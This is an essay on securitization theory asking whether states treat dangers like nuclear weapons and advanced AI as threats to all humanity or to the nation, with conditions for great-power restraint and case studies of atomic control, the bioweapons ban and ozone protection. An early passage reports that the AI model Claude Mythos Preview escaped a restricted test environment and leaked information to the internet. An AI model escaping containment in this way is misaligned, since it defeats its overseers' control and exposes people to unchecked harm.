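# When a Threat to All Humanity Outweighs National Security: The Proposed Conditions and How Advanced AI Fares on Them

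## What it means to treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity

Governments usually understand security as protecting one nation, most often against another. But scientists and some political leaders have argued that a few dangers, including nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), require protecting humanity as a whole. Scholars of international relations study such claims using securitization theory, which explains how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival, and its extension, macrosecuritization, which covers threats to something larger than a single state. The choice between nation and humanity has practical consequences, because rivals have a reason to arm when they fear each other and to restrain themselves together when they fear the same thing.

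Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview has been described in both ways. The American company withheld it from the public in April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in a media software library, and had also escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic shared a limited version with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft for defensive security work. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander took Mythos as confirmation that the United States and China need to cooperate. They wanted the two governments to open talks and share methods of red teaming in areas such as biological and chemical weapons. Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do.

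Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not safely leave in American hands alone. He wanted China to have its own equivalent, Shen (2026) reported in *Mutually assured disruption?*. In September, China's minister of state security named Mythos as a risk to the country's infrastructure, according to Stan (2026) in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*. Americans have used similar language. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Mythos the most powerful cyber weapon in history and mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive operations. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* reported that when Anthropic released successor models, the Trump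 administration ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, and the company responded by switching the models off for everyone.

All of these people agree that the model is dangerous, but they disagree about where the danger comes from. If it comes from what such models can do in anyone's hands, exchanging test methods with the other side makes everyone safer. But the exchange leaks information to a rival if the danger comes from that rival holding the model.

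### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security* (1998), building on earlier work by Wæver. Their group became known as the Copenhagen School. Its central claim is that security is a particular type of politics that people can apply to almost any issue, including armies, migration, disease and the climate.

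Securitization begins when a securitizing actor, usually someone with the standing to be heard, declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing that needs protection. The actor asks for extraordinary measures, which the theory's founders described as going "beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in *Securitization versus sovereignty?*). An audience then accepts or refuses. Until it accepts, the actor has only made a "securitizing move". The theory borrows here from the philosophy of language, where a speech act is an utterance that does something, as a promise does. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* stresses that calling something a security matter changes what people may do about it.

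The Iraq war of 2003 fits the scheme. President George W. Bush (the actor) told Americans (the audience) that Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction (the threat) endangered the United States (the referent object), and asked for an invasion (the extraordinary measure). *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, opens with Bush's success in persuading a majority of the public that Iraq had such weapons ready to use. Iraq had no such weapons, so this audience accepted a false warning, but audiences can also ignore true ones.

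Some scholars think the theory puts too much weight on how people construct threats. Rita Floyd, whose work Lewis-Jones applies to nuclear weapons in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, objects that this focus leaves out whether the threats are real, and argues that only a real threat can justify emergency measures. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, discussing the early years of the atomic bomb, distinguishes two senses of "existential threat". The first is a threat that could end humanity's future, and the second, a political sense, is one that calls for extraordinary measures. Iraq's supposed arsenal was existential for its audience in the political sense, but it never came close to threatening humanity's future. The dangers at issue here may be able to end humanity's future without being treated as grounds for extraordinary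 measures.

### From the nation to humanity

The Copenhagen School at first concentrated on what it called the middle level of world politics, where states and other large groups form friendships and enmities. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver attributed this focus to the ease with which groups of that size cast one another as threats, and to the trouble people have finding an audience when they try to securitize something at the level of the individual or the whole world. But they suspected that the school had missed something between the middle and global levels, for which they proposed the term macrosecuritization.

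Their historical examples were the Cold War and the war on terror. In each, a single story about survival tied together many smaller conflicts, so that a local civil war could become a front in the struggle between East and West. Neither story was about protecting humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver knew of attempts to rally people around threats to all humanity, first nuclear annihilation and later the environment, but in a passage that Lewis-Jones quotes they judged that the global level "has rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale".

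Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, argued in *Existential security* (2020) that when a threat could collapse civilization or cause extinction, security policy should treat humankind as what must be protected, and that a national security approach could make such threats worse. His later doctoral dissertation describes two competing narratives within each great power. In the humanity narrative, the weapon or technology is itself the enemy, and safety comes from mutual restraint and some limit on sovereignty. In the national narrative, the enemy is another state, and safety comes from strength, deterrence and a favourable balance of power.

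Leaders cannot simply hold both views, because the two can favour opposite decisions. Halting work on a dangerous weapon removes one source of danger to humanity, even if a rival gains some advantage, but it also endangers the nation because the rival may carry on. The rival's government makes the same calculation, and each side can point to the other's programme as proof that it was right. In Sears's account, humanity loses when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", which depends on the balance of power, domestic politics and what leaders believe.

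National security also has stronger institutions behind it than the security of humanity does. A president who declares a national emergency addresses a legislature that can vote money and agencies that carry out orders. A group of physicists can issue a warning on behalf of humanity, but no world body has both the authority to declare the emergency and the means to act on it. Sears concluded that the great powers fill this gap collectively. Their declarations carry weight, and they are also the ones everyone else has to persuade. The governments that would have to speak for humanity are therefore the same ones that work every day to protect their own nations from rivals.

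Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security* that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national interest. This qualifies the opposition between the framings in a way that seems right. A severe nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, would destroy the states that fought the war along with everyone else, so national survival depends on humanity's survival. On this view leaders can still care more about their own country, but they have to conclude that it cannot win the contest in any sense that matters. The framings conflict most sharply when leaders believe their country can win. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss leaders' support for restraint because their reasons are patriotic.

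### What counts as failure

Sears's dissertation defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but the response of states is not "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

Readers have objected that this definition includes the bad outcome. Someone might argue that the national framing leads to macrosecuritization failure, that such failure leaves humanity in danger, and that the national framing is therefore dangerous. The middle step is true by definition, so it adds no evidence. The argument therefore depends on the first step, a causal claim that needs support from actual cases. The definition also groups together events that have little in common. If states agreed on the danger, spent heavily and chose measures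 that didn't work, this would count as the same kind of failure as a warning that nobody heeded.

The choice of standard also affects which past attempts count as successes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, while Sears's cases include partial successes with nuclear weapons, such as the effort to stop their spread.

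A better approach separates three degrees of success. In the first, leaders say that humanity is under threat. In the second, the audiences they depend on accept this. In the third, states then take measures that require them to give up something they want. Whether the danger actually shrinks is a separate question.

What governments say about a danger is the easiest evidence to observe, but the weakest evidence that they treat it as a threat to all of humanity. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that their rhetoric about AI as a threat has converged while their measures have diverged. Speeches alone would therefore suggest far more agreement than exists.

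Acceptance matters more, but it is hard to measure. The founders held that an issue becomes a security issue "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but Balzacq and colleagues show that the founders said little about who the audience is or what acceptance looks like. A government may face several audiences at once, such as the public, the political elite, officials and scientists, and these can disagree. Before the invasion of Iraq, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support but secured Parliament's formal agreement, and Britain went to war. Balzacq and colleagues therefore advise scholars to look for the "enabling audience", whose consent empowers someone to act. A threat to humanity needs an enabling audience in each great power, and each has to be persuaded separately.

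Measures that require a real sacrifice are the best evidence of the three. Some researchers already treat a change in policy as the sign that securitization has happened, though such changes can be small or large. The talks that MacCarthy and Schonander proposed would require either government to give up very little, so holding them would reveal little about how seriously either one took the shared danger. A binding limit on a model that a government wants for its own agencies would reveal much more.

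The national framing of AI has already gone further on this scale. The American order on foreign nationals took effect within days of a product launch and led one major company to withdraw its best models worldwide. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as another successful securitization, and suggests that abstract threats meet little resistance when people have no direct experience to judge them by. The humanity framing should benefit from this too, since few dangers are more abstract than extinction, but a foreign rival is more familiar and easier to picture.

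Separating the degrees removes the circularity. Whether a national framing stops states from taking joint measures that require sacrifice becomes one question, and whether those measures reduce the danger becomes a separate factual one. Some ambiguity remains, since a state may accept a limit that requires sacrifice for reasons unrelated to humanity, such as keeping smaller countries out of the field.

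### Who acts in humanity's name

Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a concern close to that last possibility in *Existential security*, a response to Sears's article of the same name. Someone has to decide what "humanity" includes and which measures will protect it, and they expect the decision to fall to those who already hold power. They warn that existential security could become "the practices of a global security elite" and extend existing international hierarchies. They point to a long record of violence committed in the name of humanity or civilization, often against people whom the perpetrators placed outside both. Speaking of a single endangered species can also hide that some countries produce most of the risk while others are more exposed to it.

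Their other criticism concerns the difference between a threat and a risk. A threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk is a condition that might make harm possible later. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but those against a risk have no natural end, because the conditions that might one day allow a catastrophe never entirely go away. Hobson and Corry cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to planet-wide surveillance and pre-emptive policing. They also doubt that the language of security can be separated from its origins. It developed around sovereign states and their enemies, and those who apply it to the planet may bring the habits of national security with them.

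People often invoke humanity to advance one state's interests. A commentary on Mythos published by China-US Focus warns of rivalry that endangers "the common security of all mankind", then presents the moment as China's opportunity to break the West's technological monopolies. A Chinese critic could as easily suspect that an American proposal to limit advanced models, made while American companies are ahead, serves American interests. Even an agreement that both governments sincerely wanted might reduce the danger while locking every other country out of the technology.

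Hobson and Corry do not claim that the humanity framing must end in domination, and none of this shows that it must. Their argument does give a reason to check who would bear the burden of a proposed limit. A state that offers to restrict its own most advanced programme is harder to suspect than one whose proposal mainly restricts others. Hobson and Corry offer no other way of handling a danger that is both real and near, and they leave open whether such dangers have truly made national security obsolete or whether scholars only wish they had.

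## The proposed conditions and how to tell whether each is met

Sears wanted to know why the great powers accepted some dangers, but not others, as threats to humanity that called for extraordinary action. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, recalls that he counted biological weapons, nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons as cases where the powers agreed. They did not agree about climate change, biodiversity loss, AI, international control of atomic energy or a ban on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons appear in both groups, so a technology's destructiveness cannot by itself explain the difference.

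Sears's answer was consensus among the great powers. He counted a state as a great power if it could destroy humanity, which in Belfield's account meant the United States, Russia and China. He argued that consensus becomes possible when the humanity framing prevails inside these states.

Three variables in Sears's dissertation help decide which framing prevails:

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** A government that expects a rival to overtake it has reason to fear any limit that might speed the change or make it permanent.
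- **The power and interests of domestic actors.** Scientists who warn of a danger to humanity compete for the government's attention with armed forces, ministries and companies that may want the technology.
- **Leaders' beliefs about threats.** After 1945, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the case for international control of the atom only half persuaded Harry Truman, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

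These variables mostly describe states and their leaders. They can reflect scientific certainty, the timing of the harm and the cost of preventing it only indirectly, for example through what leaders believe. Other writers have given these features of the danger more weight.

### The Copenhagen School's facilitating conditions

The Copenhagen School proposed three "facilitating conditions" that make an audience more likely to accept a security claim. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) describes all three. First, the speaker has to use the language of security, which means survival, urgency and priority over other issues. Second, the speaker needs authority with the audience. Third, features of the alleged threat can help or hinder the claim. The School modeled these on the philosopher J. L. Austin's "felicity conditions", the circumstances in which an utterance takes effect.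 For example, a declaration of war has no effect if a private citizen makes it.

Stritzel finds two incompatible theories here. In one, the words create the emergency and even the speaker's authority, so prior conditions should hardly matter. In the other, success depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what setting. Stritzel prefers the second, and any list of conditions depends on something like it being true.

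According to Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, Wæver rejects reducing the theory to a diagram in which certain inputs produce securitization, which then produces exceptional measures. People may perceive a threat without anyone declaring it a security matter, and governments may take security measures without such a declaration. This is a good reason to treat the conditions as changing the odds of success, with no combination that guarantees it.

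Ruzicka (2019), in *Failed Securitization*, used the school's conditions to explain why securitization fails. A speaker may not know how to present a security claim in a particular society, may lack authority, may choose a threat that is hard to present as a security matter, or may meet an audience that refuses the claim. His example of a refusing audience is Liberia in 2014, where many people distrusted their government so deeply that they disbelieved its warnings about Ebola. Barack Obama had far more authority than Liberia's government when he called for the abolition of nuclear weapons, but he also oversaw a massive upgrade of the American arsenal.

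### An obstacle in the state system itself

Uchaev and Kvartalnov complain that existing explanations of failure over nuclear weapons and climate change are disparate and ad hoc. They propose a single obstacle, a conflict between two views of time. A warning of human extinction treats humanity's time as finite, while modern states rest on the assumption that political life will continue indefinitely. Such a warning therefore also calls the system of sovereign states into question, so policymakers tend to "eternalize" the danger, reinterpreting it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this habit through the debates on atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate cooperation between 1987 and 1992.

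In an earlier article, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) argued that the habit hides the severity of the nuclear threat and so makes nuclear war more likely. For example, if the chance of nuclear war were one per cent a year, each year would look fairly safe, but the chance over a century would be about 63 per cent.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov's explanation is more unified than a list of conditions, but it does not account well for differences between cases. The state system was present in all of them, so it cannot explain why the powers went further on biological weapons than on atomic energy. Uchaev and Kvartalnov do not count partial successes, but anyone who does still needs conditions that vary from case to case. They do identify a useful warning sign, which is that leaders promise to manage a danger permanently without ever asking whether they can keep doing so.

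### Six conditions and a scale

Together these arguments suggest six conditions. One, agreement among leaderships, comes directly from Sears. Another, stable strategic relations, is close to his first variable but broader, since two states can have a steady balance of power and still be in crisis. Lewis-Jones supports the broader version, calling for restoring great-power relations and moving towards "common security", the idea that rivals can be safe only together. Stability is supposed to help by making each side less afraid that the other will exploit its restraint.

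The history in Trenell's master's thesis, *The (Im)possibilty of ‘Environmental Security’* (2006), gives some support for this. Calls in 1977 and 1983 to treat the environment as a security matter made little impression while the superpowers feared each other. The idea became popular after the Brundtland Report, a United Nations commission's study of environment and development, took it up in 1987, as the superpowers' rivalry eased. But the science was also improving in those years, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the change was due to better relations.

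The conditions of scientific certainty and low cost both draw on the history of the nuclear bomb. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how states adopt a dangerous technology and then cannot give it up. Its author's summary, *My new article*, describes a version of the Collingridge dilemma: when a technology is new, people disagree about the threat, and by the time they agree, society is organised around the technology and removing it is expensive. Certainty is supposed to help by ruling out the argument that the danger may be imaginary. Low cost helps because fewer people have a reason to make that argument.

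The imminence condition comes from Trenell, who argues that a security claim needs outside evidence of a close, observable threat. Trenell compares environmental damage with distant famines and genocides, which often fail to move people who do not witness them. The case for shock events extends this reasoning, since a sudden disaster can supply the evidence that forecasts lack and may frighten people whom scientific reports have not reached.

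Domestic actors, Sears's second variable, matter to several of these conditions because they influence what leaders believe and often bear the burden of a limit or would profit from avoiding one. The table below gives tests that an outside observer could apply to each condition.

| Condition | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among leaderships | The top leaders of every great power tell their own officials and publics that the danger threatens all humanity | Only some do so, their statements conflict, or they say it only to foreign audiences | They dismiss the danger or describe it mainly as a rival's weapon |
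| Scientific certainty | Scientific bodies that the great powers trust agree that the danger is real and how it would arise | These bodies find it plausible but disagree about its likelihood or cause | Most reject it or have not assessed it |
| Imminence | Governments' own assessments expect grave harm within about five years, and early signs are visible | Only one of these is true | Neither is true |
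| Low cost of countermeasures | A workable measure exists that would cost states little military or economic advantage | Cheap measures would remove only part of the danger, or states could offset the losses | Every effective measure means giving up something governments consider essential |
| Stable strategic relations | Rivals talk regularly, keep crisis lines open and expect no sudden shift in power | Contacts exist but break off in disputes, or one side expects a shift | Contacts have stopped, or the rivals are in open crisis |
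| Shock events | A sudden harm or near miss occurs, and the rivals publicly trace it to the shared danger | Only one government reacts, or the cause remains in dispute | No such event occurs, or the rivals blame each other |

The cut-offs are matters of judgement. Five years is roughly one term in office, and leaders can easily leave a later danger to a successor. The test for agreement gives most weight to what leaders tell people at home, because they need those people's support.

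### Which conditions are necessary

Testing whether a condition is necessary means looking for successes that happened without it, and one clear case is enough to refute the claim. Testing whether it is sufficient means looking for failures that happened despite it. Ruzicka criticizes the field for studying successes almost exclusively, which makes the second test impossible. Sears avoided that bias, but his dissertation covers only ten cases, three of them in detail. Six conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so there are too few historical cases to establish how they interact. Part of the analysis therefore has to rely on reasoning about what a government would gain or lose.

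Suppose a government is considering a limit that its rival would also accept. As a rough model, it has reason to agree if

*p × H × r > C + q × D*

Here *p* is the probability of the catastrophe without the limit, *H* is the harm it would do, and *r* is the share of the risk that the limit would remove. On the other side, *C* is what the government gives up by complying, *q* is the probability that the rival cheats, and *D* is the damage the nation would suffer if the rival cheated. Scientific evidence can raise a government's estimate of *p*. Leaders are less inclined to discount *H* when the catastrophe is imminent. Countermeasures that require little sacrifice lower *C*, and stable relations with the rival lower *q*.

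Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) identify similar factors in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 American texts. They expect the choice between framings to depend on how dangerous AI seems, how hostile governments are to their rivals, and how much advantage governments expect from advanced AI.

In this model, strength in most of the conditions can make up for weakness in others. A government might adopt low-cost protection against an uncertain danger, or high-cost protection against one it considers certain. It might also accept a limit with a rival it distrusts if inspectors could detect cheating before it did much damage, because *D* would then be small. Certainty, imminence, low cost and stable relations all help, but none is strictly necessary. Adding up the scores in the table would be misleading, since one very favourable condition could outweigh several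 poor ones.

The condition that the remedy works is harder to drop. If *r* is zero, a government has no reason to accept the limit, whatever the degree of certainty. *My new article* describes survey evidence that fits this. Many Americans and Russians have thought nuclear war quite likely to kill them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seemed distant and they thought they could do nothing about it.

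Shocks are helpful at best and can do harm. A disaster that both governments trace to the technology raises their estimates of *p*. If each suspects the other of causing it, *q* rises instead and the limit becomes less attractive.

The model doesn't consider who benefits from a weapon and who bears the risk. A leader may enjoy the benefits while later generations bear most of the risk, so a limit can be worthwhile for humanity and still seem not worth it to everyone in office.

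Agreement is the most plausibly necessary condition, though only in a narrow sense. If each great power can destroy humanity alone, all of them have to restrain themselves, because limiting only one leaves the danger from the others. But they can have different reasons for doing so. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first dismantled biological weapons programmes on grounds of national security and negotiated a convention afterwards. The United States wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the absolute risk of a biological attack fell as a result. They give a similar example for AI, in which Washington would make companies guard their best models against Chinese theft and so make the models harder for terrorists to obtain. Such parallel measures can reduce a shared danger before leaders agree that humanity is at stake, but they cannot produce a limit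 that each side would accept only if the other did too.

### Whether consensus is a cause or another name for success

The circularity in Sears's definition of failure can also affect his idea of consensus. If consensus means that the great powers accept both the danger and the extraordinary measures against it, then reaching consensus is already most of the response, and saying that consensus causes success explains little.

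The Biological Weapons Convention illustrates this difficulty. Belfield doubts that it was a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. If the treaty proves that there was a consensus, then consensus did not bring safety. The cheating might instead prove that there never was one, but then observers can identify a consensus only after they know the outcome, so they can't use it to predict anything.

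The table avoids this problem by scoring agreement only on what leaders say, so leaders can count as agreeing even if they do nothing, and can accept limits without counting as agreeing. The order of events also matters, because cooperation can produce agreement. Officials who spend years inspecting each other's facilities may come to share a view of the danger that neither side held at the start.

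Even agreement that comes first might have no effect of its own. Strong evidence and a cheap remedy could persuade two governments separately, and each might have acted whatever the other believed. But through agreement, each government can learn that the other shares its fear. Leaders who are convinced that their rival also dreads the catastrophe have less reason to expect cheating, which lowers *q* for both sides. This gives Sears's consensus a causal role, but only if each government believes what the other says, and leaders who are behind in a technology have an obvious motive to exaggerate their fear of it.

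## What atomic energy, biological weapons and the ozone layer show about the conditions

In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 both countries signed a ban on biological weapons, and in 1987 they joined others in limiting the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists had warned of a danger that crossed borders in all three cases, but governments reached agreement only in the last two.

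### International control of atomic energy

Soon after the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, became a crash effort in 1942, some of its scientists began to worry about what would follow it. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who joined the work after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb before it was ready. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes parts of the memorandum he gave President Franklin Roosevelt in 1944, in which he warned that without an agreement on control, the bomb would bring "a perpetual menace to human security" that might outweigh any temporary advantage. He thought states could prevent a secret arms race only by opening their industry and military preparations to one another, and that they would do so only in exchange for a guarantee of common security.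 In March 1945 he wrote that an offer made after rival programmes were well advanced might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion".

Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, turned Bohr down. In September 1944 they agreed to keep the project secret and to enquire into his activities, according to *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the bomb. That same month two of the American government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated that other countries could catch up within four years and recommended sharing scientific information under international inspection.

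In July 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the American atomic bomb programme, petitioned the president with 69 colleagues. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) appealed to both national security and humanity's security, warning that if rival powers held atomic weapons without any control, American cities and those of other nations would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation".

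The American government took up these ideas only after it had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In November 1945 Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. A month later the Soviet Union agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute this openness to radical ideas partly to the war, which had convinced many people that ordinary politics had failed, and partly to the new prestige of the atomic scientists.

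Dean Acheson, under secretary of state, then led a committee to prepare an American position. It relied on five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, argued that inspectors could not police a simple ban. Much of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

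The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no government would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed and each seized what was on its soil. The United States would share its knowledge in stages and hand over its bombs at the end, but the consultants set no date for it to stop making them. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures could shorten a capable rival's five-year effort by up to a year.

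Truman entrusted the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted. According to OSTI's *international control*, an official American history, the consultants had left out punishment to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch made punishment central. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and an end to the great powers' Security Council veto on the matter.

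In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech to the commission on 14 June, Baruch spoke for humanity but also bargained for the United States. He began with "a choice between the quick and the dead" and presented the delegates as representatives of the world's peoples, but he also said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out a system of control. The veto would stay. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, quotes a historian who judged the Soviet statements on control to be deliberately vague. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said at a private meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance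 of inspection.

By October a Soviet scientific adviser worried that his country seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, cautions that this attention to wording does not mean Soviet leaders wanted an agreement or thought one possible. In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report that followed the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the vote amounted to a defeat for the plan, although talks continued until 1949.

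Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. One cause was that control had to arrive in stages, and any sequence favoured one side. Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium supplies at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs until late in the process and could walk away in between. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to learn about both before committing itself.

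Inspection created a similar problem. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme would also learn where to aim an air attack. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about this, since several American generals and writers favoured striking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was sympathetic to pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. He was worried about the danger to civilization, so his example shows that concern for humanity can lead people to favour coercion rather than mutual restraint.

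Many American officials also doubted that their country needed an agreement. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the uranium to build a bomb soon, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Wu faults the American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Baruch also spent months on the veto, which mattered little because countries could go to war against a violator without the Security Council's permission. But better diplomacy would probably not have been enough. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. Gromyko said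 forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Approaching Stalin in 1944, as Bohr wanted, might have had a better chance, though Soviet spies were already reporting on the project his allies were hiding from him.

### The ban on biological weapons

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which armies had used on a large scale and were less willing to give up. The Soviet Union wanted to negotiate the two together, and the talks stalled until the United States acted alone.

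On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the military to dispose of its stocks and limited American research to defence. He used the humanity framing with his own public, warning of global epidemics and saying that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction".

The reasoning inside Nixon's administration was more practical. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and the wind can carry them back towards the army that released them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that it was not in the United States' interest to pioneer a cheap weapon that poorer enemies could copy. The country also had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that it would respond with them if anyone used germs against it.

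Public pressure helped too. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah after nerve agent drifted from an Army test site. The accident drew attention to the biological programme as well as the chemical one. Scientists also largely agreed on the danger. In 1969 experts from 14 countries, including both superpowers, told the United Nations that nobody could predict how long the effects of large-scale use would last. The World Health Organization estimated a year later that 50 kilograms of anthrax spores, released over a city of five million people, could kill about 100,000.

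The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. According to the preamble, they do so "for the sake of all mankind". China, which Sears counted as a great power, did not join until 1984.

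The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Baruch had refused to accept this arrangement for atomic weapons, but American officials accepted it in 1972 because they expected a cheater to gain little. In terms of the rough model given earlier, they thought *D*, the damage from a rival's cheating, was so small that *q*, the chance of cheating, hardly mattered. Inspection would also have been difficult, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons.

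The Soviet government valued the weapons more highly. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, a disease both superpowers were then helping to eradicate. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the plant. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

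Ken Alibek, a leading scientist in the Soviet biological weapons program, later recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation. Without inspections, Washington could neither show that Moscow was cheating nor convince Soviet scientists that the United States had ended its own program.

The convention helped make biological weapons so disreputable that no government openly claims a right to them. But the United States gave up weapons it had already judged to be of little use, and the Soviet Union gave up nothing. The convention is therefore much weaker evidence than its preamble suggests that states will make real sacrifices for humanity.

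### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops and marine life. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Two reactions follow:

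*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged from the second reaction and can begin again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when the theory that they destroy ozone was four years old and nobody had measured a clear loss. Manufacturers could switch cheaply to pumps and other propellants. CFCs were harder to replace in their other uses, and the case for replacing them seemed to be getting weaker. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered that to between 2 and 4 per cent. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

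Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. When diplomats met in Montreal in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether the cause was chlorine, shifting winds or solar activity. The negotiators deliberately set the Antarctic hole aside and relied on the general theory of ozone depletion. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten extra years.

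Governments agreed to binding cuts while the most alarming evidence was still in dispute. On 30 September, two weeks after the signing, scientists who had flown instruments into the ozone hole announced that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) was highest. In March 1988, an international panel confirmed the role of CFCs.

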